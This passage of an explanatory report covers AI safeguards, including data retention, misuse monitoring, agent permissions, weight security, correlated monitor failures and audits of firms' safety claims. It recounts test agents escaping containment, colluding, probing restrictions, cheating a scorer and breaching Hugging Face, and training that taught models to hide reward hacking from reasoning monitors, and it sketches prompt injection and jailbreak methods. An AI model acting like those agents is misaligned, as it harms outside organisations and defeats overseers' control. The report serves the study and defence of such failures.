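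Some API features also need storage. Anthropic keeps batch jobs for 29 days and data from its code execution tool for up to 30 days. Zero-retention customers can still use these features, so one programmer who switches on code execution can take some of an employer's data outside the agreement. For customers covered by HIPAA, the American health privacy law, the API rejects most requests that use an ineligible feature. This is a much better safeguard because it doesn't rely on programmers reading the documentation.

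Anthropic has also given two different descriptions of the exceptions to its 30-day rule for the strongest models. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* exempts material that Anthropic's automated systems have flagged, while *Covered Models* exempts material under a safety investigation. Software may flag many conversations for each one that a person investigates, so the wording could greatly change how many chats are stored.

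### How many conversations a firm ends up holding

If the owner of the invented assistant deletes every conversation after 30 days, the owner holds 30 million at any time. Keeping the first-stage monitor's 5,090 daily alerts for two years means storing about 3.7 million conversations, though the last month's are already counted in the 30 million. If the owner keeps only the 181 daily alerts that pass the second stage, two years of alerts come to about 132,000.

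| What the owner keeps | Conversations held | Harmful ones among them |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, for 30 days | 30,000,000 | 3,000 |
| First-stage alerts, for two years | 3,700,000 | 66,000 |
| Alerts that pass the second stage, for two years | 132,000 | 59,000 |

The second stage reduces the number of innocent conversations in the two-year store by 98% and the number of harmful ones by only 10%. This matters because wrongly flagged conversations are often unusually private. A monitor that looks for violence and poisoning will flag novelists and nurses, but also people who are frightened of a relative. The owner gets this reduction only if it deletes the conversations that the second stage dismisses. If it kept everything that software had ever flagged, the total would stay at 3.7 million.

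Consumer services can hold far more. If the assistant saves chats until users delete them, and nobody does, it will hold 365 million after a year. If half of its conversations come from users who allow training, and the owner keeps those conversations for five years, they alone will add up to more than 900 million.

### What monitors lose when a firm deletes

OpenAI and Anthropic both argue that some misuse can be detected only by looking across many requests. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewords the same request hundreds of times, hoping one version gets past the safeguards. Espionage campaigns can spread over many sessions and accounts that each look like ordinary work.

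A monitor needs a longer history to detect a more patient attacker. Someone who sends 300 variations of a request in an afternoon can be detected even if the firm keeps text for only a day. But if a user asks six harmless-looking questions, one a week, the first and last are 35 days apart, so a firm that deletes text after 30 days never holds more than five of them at once. Keeping text for 60 days would catch this user, but it would double the number of stored conversations and still miss someone who asks one question a fortnight.

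A firm can keep risk scores for longer than the text, as Anthropic does with flagged chats. Scores take up little space and reveal much less than the text, though a record that links a named person to "self-harm" is still sensitive. Once the text is deleted, nobody can search it for a newly discovered kind of attack or check whether an old score was right.

This conflict became a commercial dispute in 2026. On 9 June Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention for its strongest models, even from business customers who had zero-retention agreements for its other models. Many of these customers, especially in regulated industries, found this difficult. On 19 August OpenAI promised to keep offering zero retention for its frontier models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI was testing a system called Private Safety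 Processing with early customers. Anthropic then announced a similar system in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, and let eligible customers use its Fable models with zero retention until the system was ready.

Both systems can leave the logs in storage that the customer controls, while software looks for patterns across requests. When the software raises an alert, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the problem and can restrict the customer, but its staff can't read the conversations. Anthropic instead sends the alert to the customer, whose staff investigate.

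Anthropic's arrangement should work well against stolen passwords, because the customer wants to catch the thief. It is weaker if the customer is misusing the model, because the customer would then be reviewing the evidence against itself. OpenAI can act against such a customer, but it has to trust an alert that it can't check. If OpenAI's monitor were as imprecise as the invented assistant's first stage, 98% of its enforcement actions would be against innocent customers, who would have to share their conversations to clear themselves. Neither company's announcement included figures on how much misuse its system catches.

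Anthropic had said it needed to retain conversations to detect some attacks, then made exceptions within months. Its real-time classifiers still cover the exempted customers, and it can withdraw the exemption. But it changed a voluntary safeguard in response to customers' objections before the replacement was ready, and self-regulation in general has this weakness.

### Studying conversations in bulk

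A firm can also learn what people do with its model without having staff read their chats. In December 2024, Anthropic described a system called Clio that does this. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a description of each group, such as "help with job applications". The system drops any group that comes from too few users, so analysts see only uses that many people share. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts that were producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation had looked suspicious.

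Anthropic has since used the method for regular reports on how people use Claude at work. In the customer-controlled systems of 2026, software also reads text that the developer's staff never see, but it looks for misuse by particular accounts, which would not show up in group descriptions.

Suppose the hypothetical assistant's owner drops every group with fewer than 50 users, and the day's 100 harmful conversations cover 20 topics. Each topic has about five conversations, so none would appear in a daily analysis. Over a month each topic has about 150, which is enough to appear if they come from different people. The analysts would learn that about 150 people had asked about poisons, but not who they were. Someone planning a shooting alone would never form a group large enough to appear, and a dangerous question with a vague summary could end up under "chemistry homework".

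Bulk analysis is therefore better for discovering new kinds of misuse than for catching the people responsible. The text must also still exist when the analysis runs, so a firm that deletes conversations immediately has to summarise each one as it happens.

### How a court overrode OpenAI's deletion promise

The New York Times sued OpenAI in late 2023 for training its models on the newspaper's articles, and other publishers joined the case. They wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence. In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to make OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May OpenAI had not said whether it would. In her *Order* of 13 May 2025, she directed it to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, including any that users asked it to delete or that privacy laws required it to delete.

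OpenAI failed to get the order overturned. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), district judge Sidney Stein considered it reasonable to infer that some users delete chats because they are using the model to infringe copyright. For about four and a half months, deleting a chat on an ordinary ChatGPT plan removed it only from the user's view.

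OpenAI explained in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that the preservation order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero retention. The zero-retention customers had no stored conversations to preserve, so they were better protected than they would have been by a promise to delete the text later.

The parties agreed to end the preservation requirement from 26 September 2025. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep the data it had already saved, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, and to continue preserving logs from accounts linked to a list of news websites. OpenAI said in October 2025 that only a small, audited legal and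 security team could access the saved data.

The publishers also won access to chats that users had not deleted. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations, sampled at random from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI had therefore kept them for months before any court ordered it to. Stein upheld the demand in January 2026. He rejected the company's privacy objection and its proposal to search for relevant chats instead of producing them all, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports. A short default retention period would have protected these users more than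 the option to delete their chats, which they had not used.

However, deleting conversations can also create legal risk for a firm. In their July 2026 motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI made billions of conversations unsearchable by deleting or compressing them. ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) reports that their lawyer accuses the company of "hiding and destroying evidence". A firm is in a stronger position if it set its deletion schedule before anyone sued and has used software to follow it ever since. It also needs a way to suspend deletion only for the records a court asks for. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports that the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling in November 2026.

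### How Anthropic changed its own promise

A firm can also change its terms without a court's involvement. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking consumers whether it could train models on their chats, and extended retention from 30 days to five years for those who agreed. Existing users who had not decided by 8 October had to choose before they could continue using Claude.

The new terms covered only new or resumed chats, so an old chat stayed under the old terms unless the user added a message to it. Users can still change their minds. Anthropic leaves deleted chats out of future training, but does not remove them from models it has already trained or from training already in progress.

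Anthropic announced the change and gave users a choice, but they couldn't rely on the original terms lasting. The date of a firm's terms therefore matters as well as their content when judging its claims. Business customers have only somewhat more protection. When Anthropic introduced mandatory retention in June 2026, customers with zero-retention agreements kept them for older models but could not use the newest models on the same terms.

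### Who may use the model

The simplest access control is an account that the firm can close. An identity check makes a ban more effective, because the banned user can't return just by signing up with a new email address. Since 2025, for example, OpenAI has asked organisations to verify themselves with a government-issued identity document before using some of its models through the API.

Such a check keeps out people who won't identify themselves and people the firm has already banned, but it lets in anyone with genuine documents and no record of misuse. The Tumbler Ridge shooter might have passed a check when she first signed up, although one might have blocked her second account. Criminals who steal a verified customer's password also get in. Anthropic reports that some of the misuse it saw in 2026 involved stolen or misappropriated business credentials, which are hard to detect without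 watching for unusual behaviour. Identity checks also conflict with data minimisation, since the firm has to protect an identity record for everyone it verifies.

Anthropic has limited access to models with strong hacking skills to organisations it approves. *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) describes Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to put Claude Mythos Preview to defensive use. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 has extra safeguards for hacking and biology and is available to anyone, while Mythos 5.2 lacks those safeguards and is available only to approved partners.

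Restricting access reduces risk even if the vetting is poor. If the invented assistant's owner offered a version without safeguards to partners who held 10,000 conversations a day, and those partners were no more trustworthy than the public, it could expect one harmful conversation a day instead of 100. But that conversation could do far more damage because the model would not refuse.

Restricted release still leaves access with the partners' employees and anyone who obtains their passwords. Vetting also addresses only what users intend. The British government's AISI was a highly reputable user, yet Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions against real organisations during its test. Restricted release gives defenders a head start only until another developer releases an equally capable model to everyone.

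### What an agent may reach

An agent needs its own access controls because it acts with permissions that somebody has given it. Under the rule of least privilege, it gets only the permissions its current task requires. An agent answering a customer's question about a late parcel should be able to read that customer's order. If it can read the orders of all 50,000 customers, anyone who tricks it may obtain them all.

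*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) divides an agent's authority into the data it may read, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. Ordinary access control covers only the data. For the other three, the paper proposes "action control", which software applies when the agent tries to act. An agent that may read an inbox would then need separate permission to send or delete messages.

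Limits on an agent's permissions hold even when the model misbehaves, provided the agent can't control the software that enforces them. They don't prevent harm from actions the agent is permitted to take. For example, an agent allowed to refund up to £50 can give every customer £50 by mistake. The employee who sets the permissions can also make them too broad.

Permissions that are safe separately can also be dangerous together. Suppose an agent may read web pages, open private files and send email. A stranger can hide in a web page an instruction to email them the files, and the agent can obey without exceeding any of its permissions. A firm should therefore review each agent's permissions as a set. For example, it might let an agent that reads outside web pages send email only to its own user.

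### Who can copy the weights

All of these controls depend on the developer keeping the only copy of the model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without accounts, monitors or logs, and can train away its refusals. The main barriers are encrypting the weights, keeping them on few machines, and requiring two people to approve access, as Anthropic does.

A firm can also limit how fast data leaves its servers. Suppose the invented assistant's weights take up a terabyte and each conversation about 10 kilobytes. A million conversations a day come to 10 gigabytes, or about 0.4 gigabytes an hour. The owner could cap outgoing traffic at 1 gigabyte an hour without affecting users, and a thief would need about 42 days to copy the weights. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025.

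Engineers who maintain these barriers may be able to get around them, particularly if two work together, by raising the cap or approving each other's requests. The stronger security standard that Anthropic introduced in 2025 was not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state-backed attackers. Nobody can recall a stolen copy, so the firm has to notice the theft while it is happening, which is far more likely if it takes 42 days than if it takes ten minutes.

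## How the measures work together and fail together

Firms run several safeguards at once because they expect each one to catch part of what the others miss. This works well when the safeguards fail for unrelated reasons, but much less well when the same requests defeat all of them. A firm that measures each safeguard separately can't tell which is happening.

### Two layers and 100 harmful attempts

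Suppose that training stops 95 of the 100 harmful attempts the invented assistant receives each day. The first-stage monitor misses one harmful conversation in ten and, for simplicity, blocks everything it flags. If the two safeguards fail independently, the monitor misses a tenth of the five attempts that get past training, so on average 0.5 attempts get through each day. Training alone would have to stop 99.5% of attempts to do as well. Two ordinary safeguards can therefore match one excellent one, and they are usually easier to build.

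The calculation uses a general rule:

P(both fail) = P(training fails) × P(monitor fails, given that training failed)

The monitor's overall miss rate is the right value for the last term only if training and the monitor fail independently. They may not, because an attempt that gets past training is often unusual in some way, and the same unusual feature may cause the monitor to miss it. If the monitor misses half the attempts that get past training, 2.5 get through each day, five times as many as before.

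| Share of attempts beating training that also beat the monitor | Successes a day | Successes a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 10% (independent failures) | 0.5 | about 180 |
| 50% | 2.5 | about 910 |
| All | 5 | about 1,800 |

The separate test results would be identical in all four rows. In the third row, for example, the monitor misses 2.5 of the five attempts that get past training and 7.5 of the 95 that the model refuses anyway, which is still 10 of the 100. The owner could truthfully report that training stops 95% of attempts and the monitor catches 90%, but nobody could tell from those figures whether harm gets through every day or never. The overlap doesn't have to be large, since the third row corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.3.

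To find the right row, the owner has to collect attempts that got past training and run the monitor on only those. Anthropic's 2025 test of its classifiers allows a similar calculation. About 86% of the automated jailbreaks succeeded against the model alone and 4.4% succeeded against the model with classifiers, so the classifiers missed roughly 5% of the attempts that training had failed to stop. That is a good result, but it applies only to the kinds of jailbreak in the test.

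### Why failures coincide

Shared training data is one reason the measures can fail together. If the model and the monitor are trained on the same list of known jailbreaks, a jailbreak missing from the list may get past both.

The measures can also fail together when the assistant and its monitor come from the same family of models. AISI describes it as typical for one frontier AI agent to monitor another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. With four options and random mistakes, they would match a third of the time. The paper finds substantially more agreement between models that share a developer or a base architecture, and also between more accurate models. A firm that upgrades its monitor may therefore reduce the number of misses while making the remaining ones more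 likely to coincide with the assistant's failures.

Buying the monitor from another company may help less than expected, because a different supplier is weak evidence that the monitor is independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares two kinds of AI judge, language models and decision models. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and passing cases from one judge to another brought only small gains. The paper does not establish whether the cause is similar training, overly literal reading or something else, and its judges were grading answers, not looking for attacks.

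The measures can also fail together because one team designed them all. If the same people define harm, write the training prompts, specify the monitor and choose the tests, a danger that none of them thought of will be missing from all four. Having outsiders write some of the tests is a fairly cheap remedy.

A single setting can also disable several safeguards at once. Suppose the owner adds a second monitor that also misses one attempt in ten, independently of the first. On average, one attempt would then get through every 20 days. But if one switch controls both monitors and staff leave it off for 2% of the year, or about a week, all five daily attempts that beat training would succeed during that time. The yearly average would rise to about one success a week. Adding ten more monitors on the same switch couldn't bring it below one every ten days.

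### When one measure weakens another

Safeguards can also interfere with each other. For example, a firm might delete the conversations its monitor needs. Less obviously, training can change the written reasoning that a monitor reads.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. During training, the features of the model's solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone monitoring the model's reasoning would have seen a great improvement, because the language of shortcuts became 61% less frequent there. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

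These figures are worse in combination than individually. If the number of hacks rose in line with the 26%, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46.

In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept discussing its hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain.

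*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, a 2025 OpenAI paper by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, found that a weaker model could catch a stronger one's reward hacking by reading its reasoning. It also found that training the stronger model against such a monitor risked teaching it to hide its intentions.

A firm can cause similar trouble without penalising the reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments with open models that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. When the researchers added a KL penalty, the standard way to keep a model close to its starting point, the model still cheated, but its written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. They saw more misbehaviour of other kinds without the penalty, so leaving it out wasn't clearly safer.

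A firm should therefore rerun its monitoring tests after every change to training, even one meant to improve safety. It should also have a plan for when written reasoning stops being useful. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) says the company would probably rely next on "AI control", meaning safeguards that should work even if a model tries to get around them.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

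In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability left their test environment and entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The incident tested nearly every kind of safeguard in this report at once, and it is unusually well documented. OpenAI published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It also invited in three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks.

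*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged messages although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same title.

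#### Which safeguards were off

OpenAI removed some safeguards to find out the most the models could do. Other safeguards had never covered this kind of test.

| Measure | State during the tests |
|---|---|
| Training | Reduced refusals of hacking requests |
| Monitoring | Production classifiers off; no monitor reading the agents' reasoning; ordinary security alerts on |
| Human oversight | On-call staff able to stop a test; no automatic review of risky actions before they took effect |
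| Access control | An isolated environment without direct internet access, but with services that many agents shared |

Switching off classifiers is reasonable when measuring ability, since testers learn little about what a model can do if it refuses every task. But it left containment as nearly the only safeguard against models that OpenAI was testing for their skill at breaking containment. OpenAI already monitored written reasoning in many of its training runs and most internal use of its coding agents, but not in these tests.

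Data minimisation mattered less, because OpenAI found no effect on customer data. However, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could read 956 of OpenAI's own stored secrets, some of which belonged to the company's security monitoring tool. Someone who holds a monitor's credentials may be able to interfere with it, so a failure of access control can also cause monitoring to fail.

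#### What training had encouraged

The behaviours behind the incident had appeared weeks earlier, during training. On 8 May, an agent filling in a spreadsheet needed files it couldn't access, and it tried to get around the restriction. Another agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it into its answer and received a reward.

OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning from its training runs and found that cheating and out-of-bounds probing had become more common during a run that contributed to the research model. The overall rate of unapproved communication between agents stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI believes this began with legitimate training in teamwork, which the models then applied where nobody had asked for it.

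Training had also produced models that rarely gave up. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those may have no solution. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

The attack didn't improve the agents' scores. Within hours they had found a way to produce answers that would have passed. But they concluded that the scoring software would also check how they had obtained the answers, although OpenAI had installed no such check. They went into Hugging Face's systems largely to learn more about the software so that they could satisfy it.

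#### When people noticed

OpenAI had at least three chances to intervene before the attack.

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue.
- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. They rebuilt it and closed the routes they knew about, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

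The managers who handled the July outage did not know how significant the agents' messages were, although colleagues had seen some of them in May. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI did not connect the breach with its own models until 20 July, after another internal alert. It told the public a day later.

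The monitoring was incomplete, but it did raise alarms. The larger failure was in how people responded to them. Three separate warnings provide much less than three layers of protection if everyone who handles one assumes that odd behaviour in a hacking test is normal, or if no one sees all three.

#### Whether the production safeguards would have worked

OpenAI maintains that the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged the activity. It gives four pieces of evidence.

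1. Its classifiers would have marked the models' answers in these tests as unsafe.
2. With the instructions and surrounding software from its products, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold.
3. Its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tried.
4. Its current monitor for written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

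The claim is plausible and should reassure customers somewhat. But OpenAI made these measurements itself and describes some of the experiments as preliminary. It had also improved the reasoning monitor using what it learned about this behaviour from the investigation. We would expect a monitor tuned on a known incident to catch that incident, so the result is much weaker evidence that it would catch the next one. Greenblatt points out that the METR and Redwood investigation did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards.

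An alert also prevents nothing by itself. Staff received one on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, and let the test go on.

The 100-fold figure also needs care because it describes each agent's tendency, but these agents shared what they found, so one agent's success could become everyone's. If each of 1,000 isolated agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a way out, one escapes on average. If the agents can communicate, there is a 63% chance that at least one finds a way out, and then all 1,000 can follow. Cutting each agent's chance 100-fold reduces the 63% to about 1%. With 30,000 agents, though, the chance would still be 26%, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands across its experiments.

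#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. It is also putting risky work behind two separate layers of network isolation, so that compromising one service is no longer enough to escape. Its technical report recommends "multiple, overlapping, and independent" controls. The half-a-day figure for the invented assistant assumes controls of this kind.

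The most useful change may be the new rule that staff must pause an activity when a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, a test continued unless staff had a reason to stop it. OpenAI will lose some research time under the new rule, because serious events are rare and many alerts will probably be false. The company is also working on software to end a test if nobody responds.

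OpenAI is changing its training too. New graders reward a model for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. They assess how a model completed a task as well as whether it did. OpenAI has to avoid repeating Google's accident, because graders that penalise a model for revealing misbehaviour in its written reasoning could weaken the monitors that the company has just extended.

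### A security failure or a misaligned model

Some commentators regard the incident mainly as a failure of ordinary security rather than of the models' training. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, published before the technical report, Dubach distinguishes what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted, and argues that thousands of recorded actions "do not make a rogue AI". Much about the incident supports this view. OpenAI had asked the models to hack, switched off safeguards, set some tasks that may have been impossible, and missed its own warnings.

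Others think training produced models with bad aims. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz, blogging as thezvi (2026), considers the events "exactly what has been predicted" and faults OpenAI for reflecting too little on its decisions and safety culture. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident "a major warning shot". In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

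The agents' reasoning supports this second view. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents recognised the attack was outside their assigned task and joined it anyway. One called it "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. The spreadsheet task is even stronger evidence, because nobody had asked that agent to hack anything. The agents also tried to disguise their cheating from the automated scorer, though the investigators rarely saw signs that they wanted to deceive people. Some agents refused to take part, so the training had not removed all their scruples.

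OpenAI accepts much of both accounts. It calls the behaviour misaligned and says that training may have reinforced it, but also describes the incident as an outlier that needed a rare combination of events. On the evidence so far, weak containment explains why the agents could get out, and training probably explains much of why they tried. Better containment would protect the next test, but a model that looks for a way round when a task is blocked may do the same in a customer's systems, where it can reach far more.

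Similar incidents elsewhere make it harder to blame everything on one company's carelessness. Axios reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the institute's own case as "one of several across the sector". AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access, added monitoring during each run and reconsidered its test design. By October it had resumed most of its work. These cases don't settle the question either, since organisations that test hacking ability in similar ways can make similar mistakes.

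OpenAI found that bad behaviour rose during a training run and then appeared in the tests, which does not prove that the first caused the second. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what outsiders would need to find the cause: the models themselves, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to search the training data for similar behaviour. The best test would be to remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour disappears. The investigation in August was much narrower. It concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so it did not cover the training in May, and OpenAI could redact the published findings. The White House accord that followed in September provides for outside auditors, who could run such experiments only if the firms gave them that much access.

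## Checking a firm's claims about its own safeguards

An auditor with full access can rerun a firm's tests, but a customer, journalist or official usually has only the firm's public statements and its answers to their questions. These are often enough to find out whether the firm based a claim on a measurement.

### Five questions to ask

Suppose the owner of the invented assistant advertises that "our safeguards stop 99.5% of harmful requests". An outsider could check the claim as follows.

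1. Find the exact claim. Copy the sentence from the firm's own policy, system card or contract, with its date, because sales staff and news reports tend to round claims up. Look at the verb. A tester can check whether a safeguard "stops" requests, but not whether the firm "aims to" stop them.
2. Ask what it covers. This means which model versions, products, languages and kinds of harm, and whether the claim includes the firm's internal use of models it has not released. The owner's figure might apply to the public website and leave out business customers.
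3. Ask for the measurement. The owner calculated the figure from separate tests of training and the monitor, so it holds only if the two fail independently. A direct test of both together, in which 3 of 600 attempts succeeded, would also give 99.5%. It would put the true number at between about 0.1 and 1.5 successes a day, if the attempts resembled real ones.
4. Ask who checked it. Find out who paid them, whether they helped to design the safeguard, what they could see, and what the firm removed from their report.
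5. Ask what happens when it fails. Somebody should receive the alert, have the authority to stop the product, and know whom to tell. Ask for a past example too. A firm that has never found a failure has probably not looked hard, since British government testers got past the safeguards of every system they had tried by December 2025.

A firm may have good security reasons for refusing to disclose some of this, but it can usually give a number without revealing the method behind it, such as how many employees could copy the weights.

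The table applies these questions to each measure.

| Measure | Usual claim | Evidence that would support it | What would remain unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from feedback | "We train our models to refuse harmful requests" | This version's failure rate on harmful prompts that outsiders wrote, with the number of tests and the refusal rate on harmless prompts | How it responds to wordings nobody tried, or when it does not suspect a test |
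| Monitoring | "We monitor for misuse" | The catch rate and false-alarm rate, the base rate behind any precision figure, and the catch rate on attempts that got past training | What happens in traffic the monitor does not read, and on copies outside the firm's control |
| Human review and approval | "Trained staff review alerts" or "a human approves every action" | Alerts per reviewer per day, and the share of planted errors that reviewers or users catch | Whether they would notice a kind of harm nobody planted |
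| Data minimisation | "We keep only the data we need" | A deletion date for every copy, a search for deleted test conversations, and ε for any claim of differential privacy | Whether a court or a new policy will extend storage, and what the model has memorised |
| Access control | "Only authorised people can reach our models" | Access logs that match approvals, and the result of a simulated theft | Whether insiders working together, or a government's hackers, could get through |

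Even careful firms have the gaps in the last column, so customers need not reject a supplier for having them, but they have reason to distrust one that claims to have none. A firm that really runs a measure should already have most of the evidence in the third column, and a large customer can ask to see it under a confidentiality agreement.

### How the promises of 2023 fared

Seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 on what each company had published by the end of 2024.

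The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point if they found one of its own public documents showing that it had kept that part of the commitment. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, or 25 out of 30, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%, while Apple scored 13.3%.

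The companies did worst on protecting model weights, which is a form of access control. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 got nothing. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but its own company scores rule that out. Only five companies scored at all, and none got more than two points out of three, so the average can't exceed 21%.)

These scores measure public disclosure. A company got zero if its documents showed too little or if the researchers found none. Most of the commitments included no promise to publish anything, and a company may reasonably keep quiet about how it guards its weights. But Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company had publicly met each of the three requirements on weights, so the others could probably say more than they do.

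The scoring could also be generous. A company that makes no images or audio automatically got the four points for marking AI-generated images and audio, which added 13 percentage points to its score. All 16 companies got a point for belonging to a government-run consortium where they could share information, whether or not they shared any. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material. The promises were so vague that the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 scores.

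A score also can't show whether a company changed anything because of its promise. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, averaged 74.4% and other companies averaged 40.7%, but the members may already have been doing what they promised.

Later ratings are no more favourable. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter limits on AI, published grades from a panel of experts. Anthropic and OpenAI got C+, Google DeepMind got C, and five other developers got D or D−. In the same month the *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which covers what developers disclose about their models, reported that the average score had fallen from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40. IBM scored 95 on that index but 53.3% for its White House commitments. The two ratings measure different things, so both can be right, but a firm can advertise whichever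 looks better, which is why it helps to check what a rating measures.

### The White House Accord

Nobody had the job of checking whether companies kept their 2023 commitments. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is mostly about who does the checking. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, although the government's December statement names SpaceX, another Musk company, instead of xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers that each company should set up.

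1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. They cover risks such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons, and should stop models from breaking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
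4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone else and makes sure that the company acts on them.

A firm uses several layers of checks so that the people who run a safeguard are not the only ones who report on it. Suppose the staff who run the invented assistant's monitor say it catches 90% of harmful conversations. The internal team plants 100 test cases, and the monitor catches 90. The external auditor writes 100 cases without seeing the team's, and the monitor catches 60. A committee that receives both results knows that the internal team's cases were too easy. It would not have learned this if the auditor had reused the team's cases, because both tests would have given the same result.

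The accord itself set no dates. According to Stan, the companies agreed in December to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that they "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the same day. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet every date without an auditor having examined anything. The deadline for hiring the auditor is also a month before the deadline for the minimum standards, so the auditor will at first have to use its own standards.

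Nobody has announced a penalty for breaking the accord. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding". According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

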